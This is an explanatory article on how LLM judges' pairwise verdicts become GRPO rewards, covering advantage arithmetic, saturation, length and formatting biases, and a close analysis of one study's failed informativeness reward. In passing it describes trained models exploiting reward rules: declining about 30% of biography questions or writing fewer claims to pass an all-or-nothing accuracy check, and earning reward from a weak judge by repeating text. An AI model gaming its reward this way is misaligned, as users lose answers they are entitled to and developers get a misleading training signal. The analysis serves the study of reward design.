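# Length and accuracy biases of LLM judges when pairwise win rates are used as reinforcement learning rewards

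## How a judge's verdict becomes a training reward

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict existing text and then adjust it to give more useful answers. One way to do this is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and something outside the model assigns each answer a number, called the reward. An algorithm then changes the model's internal parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same cycle.

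The reward can come from a second language model, the judge, which receives a question and two answers and picks the better one. One answer comes from the policy, and the other is a baseline response used for comparison. The policy earns a reward when the judge prefers its answer. Averaged over many answers, this reward is the share of comparisons the policy wins, so it is called a win-rate reward. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this method as the main training signal for conversational helpfulness in a model with 501 billion parameters.

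In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a pairwise win-rate reward to make a model's answers more informative, but the number of facts in the answers did not meaningfully rise. How this can happen depends on what the judge's verdict measures and how the training algorithm uses it.

### Why developers compare answers

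A program can check the final answer to a maths problem or run tests on a piece of code. But a request to introduce a historical figure has no answer key, because many different texts would answer it well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that no consistent and precise method exists for verifying the facts in a long answer. People can check the facts by hand, but this is slow and expensive.

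Claim checking is the nearest substitute. A claim is a single checkable statement extracted from a longer answer. One language model splits the answer into claims, a search engine or a reference text supplies evidence, and a language model then decides for each claim whether the evidence supports it. The instructions that Wang and colleagues wrote for their checker include a toy case. The reference text states only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits, and the answer has four sentences:

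| Sentence in the answer | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| "Apples are red." | Supported |
| "Bananas are green." | Contradicted by the text |
| "Bananas are cheaper than apples." | Unsupported, since the text gives no prices |
| "Enjoy your fruit!" | Not a claim |

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, which here is one in three. Detail level is the number of supported claims, which here is one. The two can change separately. If the policy drops the second and third sentences, precision rises to 100% while the detail level stays at one. If it keeps them and adds that bananas are yellow, the detail level doubles but precision rises only to one half.

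Neither measure is the same as length. Chen and colleagues note that a model can make an answer longer with invented facts without raising its detail level. A short sentence can also contain more than one claim, as in "apples are red and bananas are yellow."

Claim checking does not measure relevance, however. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail but told the reader almost nothing about Wildes. In the extreme, a model could score well by reciting the same accurate article in reply to every question. A judge that reads the question alongside two candidate answers can mark such a reply down, so Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison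 one of the three parts of their reward. They did not rely on the judge to check facts, because even strong models make errors when they assess long answers.

A judge could also grade each answer alone, say from 1 to 10. Reflection AI tried this and found that the scores within each group of answers spanned only about a quarter of the available range, making it hard to tell good answers from mediocre ones. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models of about 8 billion parameters each, once with a direct 1–10 score as the reward and once with a win-or-lose comparison against an answer written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Comparison raised the average score across five chat and writing benchmarks from 35.8 to 39.9 for the Llama model and from 63.0 to 67.0 for the Qwen model.

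That is decent evidence for comparison, with some reservations. For both models, direct scoring did slightly better on two of the five benchmarks, one of which tests creative writing. The evaluation also resembled training by comparison more than training by direct scoring, because GPT-4o graded every benchmark and three of the five report win rates.

### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a model for mathematics. Each training step begins with a batch of questions. The policy (the model being trained) writes a group of answers to each question, and the answers differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, but groups of eight are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that these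 answers measure how the policy currently handles the question and that no user reads them.

The judge then compares each of the policy's answers separately with a baseline response, given the question and both texts. In the simplest set-up, the baseline stays the same for the whole group. The judge's instructions define "better". Reflection AI gave its judge nine criteria, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. Wang and colleagues told theirs to prefer the answer with more information and to ignore accuracy.

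Judges also have a position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second) regardless of its content. Order-swapping counters this bias by having the judge compare each pair twice, with the answers reversed the second time. Only verdicts that agree across both orders count, as in the evaluations in *RoVRM* (2024), a paper on judging answers about images.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge. Reflection AI avoided the extra calls by fixing the order for each question. Every answer in a group then gets the same help or handicap from its position, and comparing answers within the group cancels it. The cancellation is exact only if position adds the same amount to every verdict. If the bias were strong enough to make every answer win, the verdicts would be identical and the comparison would show no difference between the answers.

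Next, the trainer turns each verdict into a reward, in the simplest form 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. It converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how far each answer's reward lies above or below the average for its group. Finally, it updates the policy, applying each answer's advantage to every token in that answer. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in the same context, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO limits how much a single update can change the probabilities. Its original form also penalizes drifting far from a reference copy of the model, but Wang and colleagues removed that penalty. The updated policy then answers the next batch of questions.

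### From rewards to advantages

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates how much reward to expect with a second trained model, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO saves that expense by using the group mean, the average reward of the answers to the same question. Its advantage is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and leaves out the division:

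advantage = reward − group mean

Suppose the policy writes four answers and the judge prefers two of them to the baseline response. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Under GRPO the two winners get (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and the two losers get (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. Under Dr. GRPO the values are +0.5 and −0.5. The same arithmetic covers the other cases:

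| Wins out of four | Group mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantage (winner / loser) | Dr. GRPO advantage (winner / loser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.25 / −0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 (no losers) | 0 (no losers) |

A win counts for more when fewer of the four answers win. When all four win, the policy learns nothing from the question because no answer stands out. This is called saturation.

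Bay and Yearick give the general rule for rewards of 1 and 0. If k of G answers win, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G. They also prove that the whole update for the question pushes the policy away from the losing answers and towards the winning ones, with a strength equal to the standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. They study maths answers that a checker marks right or wrong, but the algebra depends only on the rewards being 1 or 0, so it also holds for a judge's verdicts.

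The two versions differ in lopsided groups. With one win in eight, GRPO's update is about 66% as strong as it would be for an even split, and Dr. GRPO's is about 44% as strong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats the extra weight GRPO gives to very easy and very hard questions as a bias, and removes the division to correct it.

GRPO also divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer, and this second division affects answer length more than the first. If two winning answers have the same advantage but one has 100 tokens and the other has 400, each token of the shorter answer is reinforced four times as strongly, so among winning answers the policy drifts towards shorter ones. Among losing answers it drifts towards longer ones, because a longer answer receives a smaller penalty per token.

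Dr. GRPO drops this division as well. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compares the two algorithms on a small Qwen model learning to solve maths problems. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO even after the reward began rising more slowly, while wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. The experiment used no judge, so the optimiser alone can make answers longer or shorter during training. A change in length is therefore weak evidence of what a judge prefers unless we know which version of the algorithm was used. Chen et al. and Huang et al. both computed advantages as Dr. GRPO does.

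### Other forms of the reward

When the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, an answer that barely beats the baseline response gets the same reward as one that is far better. Reflection AI preserved some of this difference by having its judge choose one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, and mapping the levels onto a scale from 0 to 1.

Another way to get a graded reward is to use the judge's token probabilities. Before a language model outputs a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. If the judge must end with "A" or "B" and the policy's answer is A, the trainer can use the probability of "A", such as 0.9 or 0.6, as the reward.

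*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building rewards from rankings, identifies two weaknesses in this form. First, many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and that reasoning has usually settled the final letter before they reach it, so the letter's probability no longer shows how much better one answer is. Second, the probability reflects the judge's confidence, and a judge can be very confident about a very small difference. Reflection AI had a similar problem during training. The rewards it derived from the judge's raw preference scores were close to the maximum even when the policy's answer was hardly better than the baseline response, or no better.

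The trainer can instead use several baseline responses and count how many of them each answer beats. Suppose there are three baselines, one weak, one middling and one strong, and the four answers in a group beat 3, 2, 1 and 0 of them. The group mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, so the GRPO advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With only the middling baseline, the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the best and second-best answers would be rewarded equally. Using three baselines takes 12 judge calls for this group instead of four.

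*RRC* reports that the count reward produced a higher win rate than the probability reward on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, 39.4% against 35.8%, with 8-billion-parameter judges and a policy that reasons before it answers. Some of the gain may come from a difference in baselines, because the probability run compared each answer with a fresh one from the current policy, while the count run used answers from a fixed reference model.

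Counting wins can also produce a reward without a baseline response. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) tests, among other methods, one that compares every answer in a group with every other and uses each answer's share of wins as its reward. If the judge allows no ties, every comparison produces one winner and one loser, so the group's mean reward is always one half. The rewards rank the answers within a group, but their average cannot show whether the policy is improving.

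## An experiment in which a win-rate reward did not produce more detailed answers

Wang and colleagues were mainly trying to reduce hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models present as fact. With their accuracy reward, the policy learned to avoid errors by writing less. The win-rate reward was one of three incentives they tried to counter this.

### The models and the reward

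The experiment trained two small models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-0530 and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on a mixture of short and long questions. Some of the long questions came with a web document of 32,000 to 80,000 characters, which the policy had to use for its answer. Others asked for an open-ended answer from memory, such as an introduction to the tennis player Rafael Nadal, and only the checker saw the source documents. Wang and colleagues built the memory questions from trivia that MiMo had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so the policy's knowledge of the topics was often unreliable.

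GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did all the grading. For long answers the reward was:

reward = accuracy − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × density penalty

Accuracy is 1 if the evidence supports every claim in the answer and 0 otherwise, so one bad claim in twenty costs as much as twenty bad claims. The format penalty applies to garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty is 1 for an answer that covers the question and adds nothing, 0.5 for one with some further relevant information, and 0 for a rich and comprehensive one. An answer without format errors can therefore earn six different rewards:

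| | Rich answer | Some extra information | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim supported | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| At least one claim unsupported | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The policy can gain at most 0.2 from detail, a fifth of what it can gain from accuracy. The accuracy test is also strict. The checker is instructed not to use its own knowledge and to mark a sentence as unsupported unless it can quote a clear passage that supports it, so a true statement fails if it isn't in the documents.

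### Fewer claims under the main recipe

Wang and colleagues measured the results on three benchmarks. LongFact asks for long factual answers on many subjects, FActScore asks for biographies, and FACTS Grounding asks questions about a supplied document. The table shows each model before and after training with their final recipe, in which the policy condenses its reasoning into a summary and the checker also grades that summary. The last column, the detail level, is the number of claims multiplied by the share that are correct.

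| Benchmark and model | Claims per answer | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, MiMo | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| FActScore, MiMo | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| FActScore, Qwen3-4B | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| FACTS Grounding, MiMo | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
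| FACTS Grounding, Qwen3-4B | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

These runs used the density penalty without the win-rate reward, and they show the problem that the win-rate reward was meant to solve. The total number of claims fell in all six rows, and the number of correct claims fell in five. On LongFact, both models gave over a quarter fewer correct claims after training, although most of their claims before training were correct.

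Qwen3-4B's biographies are the exception, with half as many claims after training but more correct ones. The trained model declined to answer about 30% of the biography questions. If those refusals contained no claims, the biographies it did write averaged about 11 claims, rather than the 8 averaged over all replies.

Refusing is a sensible strategy under this reward. A refusal makes no claims that could be unsupported, so it passes the accuracy test. Even with the full density penalty, it earns 0.8, while a detailed answer with a 70% chance of being entirely correct earns only 0.7 on average.

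The density penalty may also have encouraged detail less than its description suggests. The published grading prompt scores completeness on three levels, which seem to correspond to the penalty's three levels. Only an explanation that is "complete, clear, and concise" gets the top score, and an "overly verbose" answer gets a lower one, so a policy can satisfy the wording with a short, tidy answer.

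### Three incentives for detail

Wang and colleagues compared the density penalty with two alternatives. Both use an answer from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

One is the win-rate reward, called "Informative Win-Rate". The judge compares the policy's answer with a baseline answer from the earlier model. The policy receives +1 if the judge finds its answer more informationally dense, regardless of accuracy.

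The other is the number of claims in the policy's answer divided by the number in the baseline response, capped at 1. If the baseline has 20 claims, an answer with 10 scores 0.5. Because of the cap, the policy gains nothing by making more claims than the baseline. Every claim counts, whether or not the evidence supports it.

The win-rate reward did not meaningfully raise the number of claims per answer. The ratio reward did, mostly late in training, but it produced the lowest accuracy of the three rewards on all three benchmarks. The density penalty and the win-rate reward both gave steadier accuracy with shorter answers.

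Wang and colleagues show this comparison as training curves over 100 steps, with one curve per incentive and no table of final values. The curves are probably for MiMo, since the scale for FACTS Grounding goes up to 14 claims and Qwen3-4B started at 8.5. With 100 questions each for LongFact and FActScore, chance alone can move the share of fully correct answers by several points.

A more serious gap is that the comparison has no run without an incentive for detail. The accuracy reward was pushing the number of claims down throughout, so the win-rate reward may have slowed the fall without reversing it. The result supports the conclusion that the win-rate reward did not make answers more detailed, but does not establish that it had no effect.

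### The authors' explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest that the baseline responses were long and full of hallucinations, so the judge consistently preferred the policy's shorter, more accurate answers. They call this a hypothesis and do not report the win rate or any example verdicts.

The data support the part about the baseline responses. Before training, every claim was correct in 32% of MiMo's LongFact answers, 35% of its FACTS Grounding answers and 1% of its biographies. Most baseline responses therefore contained at least one error that the judge could find, although outside the biographies only about one claim in seven was wrong.

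Wang and colleagues meant the judge to ignore accuracy, so their explanation works only if the judge noticed the errors and counted them anyway. There is some evidence that judges mix criteria in this way. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and told them not to mix the criteria. For most pairs of criteria, the scores had a correlation above 0.93, so an answer that did well on one nearly always did well on the other. This is partly because good answers are often good in several respects, and GPT-OSS-120B was not among the four judges. Still, the result makes it quite plausible that accuracy can affect a judge's verdict on density.

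In one example from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. This suggests that a judge may fail to detect errors.

The reasoning also has a gap, because a judge's preference for the policy's answers over the baseline responses does not in itself push the policy towards short answers. If every answer in a group wins, they all get the same bonus, and the bonuses cancel out. To favour brevity, the judge would have to pass the shorter answers in the group more often than the longer ones. If it "consistently" prefers the policy's answers, the win-rate reward is saturated, and only the accuracy reward would shape the answers.

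At the first training step, the policy and the earlier model are identical, so their answers are equally long and error-prone, and each should win about half the time. Something must have made the policy's answers shorter and more accurate before the judge could favor them on those grounds, and the accuracy reward is the most likely cause. If so, the judge's preference for accuracy may explain why the win-rate reward failed to undo the change, but not how the change began.

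### Density as content per word

The judge may instead have followed its instructions and taken "density" literally. Suppose the policy's response has 12 claims in 150 words and the baseline response has 20 claims in 400 words. The baseline response contains more information, but the policy's is denser, with 8 claims per 100 words against 5. A judge comparing density could reasonably choose the shorter response without checking any facts. If the judge counted only correct claims, a baseline response full of errors would do even worse, and the verdicts would match the paper's hypothesis.

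Wang and colleagues do not print the prompt for the win-rate judge, so its exact wording is unknown. They asked for a concise explanation in their other grading prompt, which shows that they did not always equate detail with length. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of language models as judges, cites research in which judges often relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. A judge can easily do this when the criterion is a loosely defined word such as "density".

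Feuer and colleagues found that conciseness had little influence on their judges' overall verdicts. This is mild evidence against a general preference for compact answers among LLM judges, but these judges were not instructed to reward density.

### Saturation at either end

The authors' explanation implies saturation by wins. Saturation by losses is at least as plausible if the judge did what Wang and colleagues intended.

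Suppose the accuracy reward has already shortened the policy's answers to between 8 and 12 claims, while the baseline response has 20. A judge that favours the more informative text will reject all of them. Answers with 8 and 12 claims then both get zero, so the win-rate reward does not favour the longer one. The claim ratio does, because it gives them 0.4 and 0.6. This would explain why the claim ratio worked and the win-rate reward had no effect, even if the judge correctly identified the more informative response every time.

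Knowing the missing win rate would resolve much of this, since a rate near 100% would fit the paper's explanation and a rate near zero would contradict it.

In a later experiment, a win-rate term did not add detail even though it was not saturated overall. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a reward designed by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues that combines factual precision with a win against a reference answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B once with the win term and once without it. Biographies averaged 10.1 supported claims with the term and 10.5 without, and answers to general factual requests averaged 17.7 and 18.2. The judge preferred the trained model's answer in about a third of cases, so its verdicts still had plenty of room to vary.

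This experiment is a weak parallel, though. The average win rate could hide some questions on which every answer won and others on which every answer lost. The judge assessed relevance and general quality, not density. Amatya and colleagues also trained for only 400 steps, about 11% of the original schedule, and neither version changed much. The win term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. A third of the answers won, which implies that the term's weight was roughly 0.1, so it may have been too small to matter.

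### The cost of one more claim

The same could be true in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Even a judge that always rewarded detail would have had little influence if adding claims risked too much of the accuracy reward.

How much is too much depends on the weight of the win-rate reward, which Wang and colleagues do not state. They describe the reward as +1 for a win. The calculation below assumes a weight of 0.2 because the reward replaces the density penalty, which has that weight, in the comparison.

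Take an answer that has a probability of 0.8 of being fully correct. Its expected accuracy reward is 0.8. Now add k claims, each correct with probability q, and assume that errors occur independently. The expected accuracy reward drops to 0.8 × qᵏ. If the longer answer is certain to win and the shorter one certain to lose, adding the claims is worthwhile as long as the loss is smaller than the bonus:

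0.8 × (1 − qᵏ) < 0.2, which means qᵏ > 0.75

| Reliability of each extra claim | Most extra claims for which the bonus covers the loss |
|---|---|
| 99% | 28 |
| 95% | 5 |
| 90% | 2 |
| 80% | 1 |

If each claim is 95% likely to be correct, adding five claims lowers the expected reward by 0.18, and adding six lowers it by 0.21. At 80%, adding one claim lowers it by 0.16, and adding two lowers it by 0.29. The policy can therefore add a fair amount of detail without losing too much reward on subjects where its claims are reliable, but almost none elsewhere.

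Even this is an overestimate, because extra claims rarely turn a certain loss into a certain win. If they raise the chance of winning from 50% to 80%, the expected bonus grows by only 0.06, which is enough to offset the risk of adding one claim at 95% reliability, but not one at 80%.

The relevant reliability is the chance that the checker accepts the claim, which is lower than the chance that the claim is true. Amatya and colleagues had two people audit a similar claim checker. In the cases where both people agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If a claim has a 95% chance of being true, a checker told to be extremely strict could well have only an 80% chance of accepting it.

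Graded accuracy rewards penalize a wrong extra claim much less than an all-or-nothing rule does. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, the accuracy part is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. If an answer has ten supported claims, adding a wrong eleventh lowers this part from 0.91 to 0.83. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the same mistake lowers it from 1 to 0. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) goes further and adds up a score for each claim, giving 1 point if the claim is correct and subtracting a fixed amount whether it is right or wrong. If that amount were 0.5, a claim with an 80% chance of being correct would add 0.3 on average, however many other claims the answer contained.

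### How far the arithmetic explains the result

Other experiments with all-or-nothing rewards also produced shorter answers, without a win-rate judge. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a reward of 1 when a checker found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. On biographies, the total number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This rule is less strict than Wang and colleagues', because a claim that the documents don't mention can still pass.

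They also kept the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a weak penalty, the answers became too short to be useful, and tripling it prevented this. Wang and colleagues trained without this penalty, so only the incentive for detail kept their policy's answers from becoming very short.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with the same contradiction-based reward and scored them on a measure that combines precision with detail. Qwen3-4B's average barely changed, from 60.6 to 59.7, as one would expect if the policy traded detail for precision. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 61.5 to 68.1.

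An all-or-nothing accuracy reward can easily explain the fall in claims. It doesn't explain as well why the win-rate reward failed where the claim ratio succeeded, because both had to offset the same accuracy reward. With a baseline response of 20 claims and a weight of 0.2, each additional claim raises the ratio's contribution by only 0.01. In the example above, adding a claim that is 95% likely to be correct lowers the expected accuracy reward by 0.04, so by this arithmetic the ratio should have failed too.

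Perhaps the ratio had a larger weight. It may also have worked mainly on hard questions, where a long answer was almost certain to contain an error. If an answer has only a 2% chance of being fully correct, adding a claim that is 80% reliable lowers that chance to 1.6%, and the gain from the ratio outweighs the loss. The drop in accuracy under the ratio fits either possibility. But if the two incentives had equal weight, the difference between them must come from the verdicts. Either the judge was not favouring answers with more claims, or it was giving the same verdict to whole groups of answers.

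This argument depends on the assumed weight. If a win really added a full point, it would outweigh the entire 0.8 at stake in the example, and the policy could increase its total reward by adding as many claims as it needed to win. In that case, the accuracy reward could not explain the result.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates the comparison of weights further. Consider four answers that cover every combination of accuracy and verdict, with a win worth 0.2:

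| Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, wins | 1.2 | +1.18 |
| Fully correct, loses | 1.0 | +0.78 |
| Contains an error, wins | 0.2 | −0.78 |
| Contains an error, loses | 0 | −1.18 |

Accuracy mostly determines the advantages here, as the weights suggest. But if all four answers are fully correct, or all four contain an error, and two of them win, the advantages are +1 and −1, just as they would be if a win were worth a full point. In such groups, the judge's verdicts alone determine which answers the policy learns from.

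It is unclear whether training included these groups. Wang and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which discards questions on which all the answers get the same result and replaces them with others. Filtering on accuracy alone would have removed these groups, where the win-rate reward had the most influence, while filtering on total reward would have kept them.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

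More than one of these explanations could be true. For instance, the accuracy reward may have shortened the answers, and the judge's verdicts may then have become uniform. The following controls would help distinguish between the explanations.

| Control | What the outcome would reveal |
|---|---|
| Record how many answers in each group win throughout training | Groups that nearly all win or nearly all lose point to saturation, and the direction tests the authors' account |
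| Correct the errors in the baseline responses, keep their length and number of claims, and judge the pairs again | If the policy's answers now win less often, accuracy was affecting the verdicts |
| Ask the judge which answer contains more information in total, instead of which is denser | If the longer answers now win, the judge had been measuring content per word |
| Repeat training with a larger weight on the win, or with a graded accuracy reward | If the number of claims rises, the all-or-nothing reward had been outweighing the judge |
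| Train with the accuracy reward and no incentive for detail | If the answers become even shorter, the win-rate reward had been slowing the fall |

The first three need no new training if the answers and verdicts from the original runs still exist. Wang and colleagues compared their all-or-nothing accuracy reward with a softer version in a separate experiment, but did not test the softer version together with the win-rate reward.

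## Whether judges prefer longer or shorter answers

Wang and colleagues' explanation requires a judge that chose short answers over long ones, but studies from 2023 and 2024 mostly found the opposite. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites two of them as evidence that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality. Reward models, which score one answer at a time, had the same tendency. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues ran 4,000 answers through a reward model trained on human preferences and found that longer answers got higher scores. They warn that training on such scores often makes a model wordier without making its answers more helpful.

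### Length and information

A judge might favour long answers for their length alone, or because they usually contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. Hu and colleagues estimate it with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is once the question is known.

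The experiments used the 805 questions of AlpacaEval. In the main experiments, GPT-4 wrote all the answers and judged them against its ordinary answers. To lower desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant, GPT-4 was prompted to write biased, inconsistent, illogical, rambling or toxic answers. Each of these types won far less than half of its comparisons. Pasting the ordinary answer three times in a row, which triples the length without adding information, also brought the win rate below 50%, so GPT-4 was not simply rewarding length.

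In the next experiment, models were asked for concise or detailed answers, without any instructions that affected desirability. Against baseline responses, the concise answers won 15.96% of the time and the detailed ones 65.83%. When the baseline responses were of similar length, the detailed answers won only 55.36% of the time, so their lead over 50% shrank by about two-thirds.

Favouring detail is not necessarily a bias, though, since people may favour it too. Hu and colleagues had 25 people working in the tech industry compare the same answers, and the detailed ones won 61.61% of the time and the concise ones 10.81%. The concise answers did worse with these raters than with GPT-4.

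In another test, GPT-4 wrote answers within fixed word limits. The baseline responses averaged 364 words.

| Average words | Entropy per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The win rate fell at the longest setting even though entropy was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for instance less consistency. But they have no measure of desirability apart from the win rate, so they could explain any unexpected drop this way.

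Information mass also differs from detail level, which is the number of supported claims. A policy can raise its information mass with false statements, because an invented date can be as unpredictable as a real one.

As a judge, Llama 3 70B gave results similar to GPT-4's, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B gave the repeated text a far higher win rate. A policy trained against the smaller model could earn rewards just by repeating itself.

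### Tests that add or remove words

A more direct test is to change an answer's length and keep everything else as similar as possible. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs from a base answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178. The expansion was supposed to elaborate without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The measure is:

length preference = share of verdicts for the longer answer − share for the shorter answer

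The length preference runs from −1 to +1. Another 25 pairs compare a full answer of about 485 words with a copy cut off at about 182 words, so the longer answer really is more complete. The table shows the length preference on the expanded pairs under three prompts, and how often each judge chose the full answer under the plain prompt.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, scoring criteria and both orders | Chose the complete answer |
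|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length, while Claude and GPT-4o are better at penalising filler. The evidence about Claude is weak, because its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts in 50 and became positive under both of the other prompts. GPT-4o's score rose by about 0.3 under a different prompt, so a judge's length preference is not fixed.

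In 16 of the 50 pairs, the expanded version was shorter than the base answer. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so their "longer answer" was not the one meant to contain padding. The scores are therefore a better measure of how judges treat length than of how they treat filler.

The truncation results are clearer. Even Llama chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 22 of 25 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for short answers. However, judges may have rejected truncated answers mainly because they looked unfinished, rather than because they lacked information.

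*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 500 pairs of answers to maths and science questions. Both answers in a pair were meant to be correct and complete, but one was clearer. GPT-4 Turbo padded one answer in each pair, and the judges compared the pair again.

A judge biased toward padding makes extra mistakes when the worse answer is padded, while a judge biased against it makes them when the better answer is padded. An earlier benchmark had padded only the worse answer, so a judge with a strong bias against padding would have looked perfectly robust. Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of padding the better answer as well as the worse one.

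Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so the measure subtracts these random changes:

excess = share of verdicts that change after padding − share that change when the same prompt is sent again

Lukassen and colleagues subtract the percentage of verdicts that change when a comparison is repeated from the percentage that change after padding. If 12% change after padding and 2% change on repetition, the excess is 10 points. They call a judge biased only if they are confident that the excess is above 5 points. All five judges from 2026 met this standard when the better answer was padded. They penalized the padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. The effect remained even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

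Some of these changed verdicts may have been correct, because the original answers differed mainly in clarity and padding could have made the padded answer the worse of the two. Either way, a policy that added filler would lose comparisons decided by these judges.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, changed both answers at once. They shortened the better one, lengthened the worse one, and calculated:

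sensitivity = verdicts that went from correct to wrong ÷ verdicts that were correct before the change

The rate was 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 30.5% for o4-mini, 41.2% for Qwen3-8B and 66.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This test can only detect a preference for long answers, because a judge that preferred short ones would keep choosing the better answer.

Shortening an answer can remove useful content, which would make some of the reversals reasonable. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the 291 of 500 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the originally better answer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured longer answers in Soumik's tests, so this filter may have discarded pairs in which it chose the worse answer only because of length. The real rates could be higher or lower than the reported ones.

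### Pairs that nobody edited

During training, the answers in a group differ in many ways besides length. A longer answer may be padded, but it may also be more complete, contain more errors or have more headings and lists. Formatting alone can have a large effect on a judge's preference. Four of Soumik's five judges favoured Markdown formatting over plain prose with the same content, by 0.40 to 0.76 on the same scale from −1 to +1.

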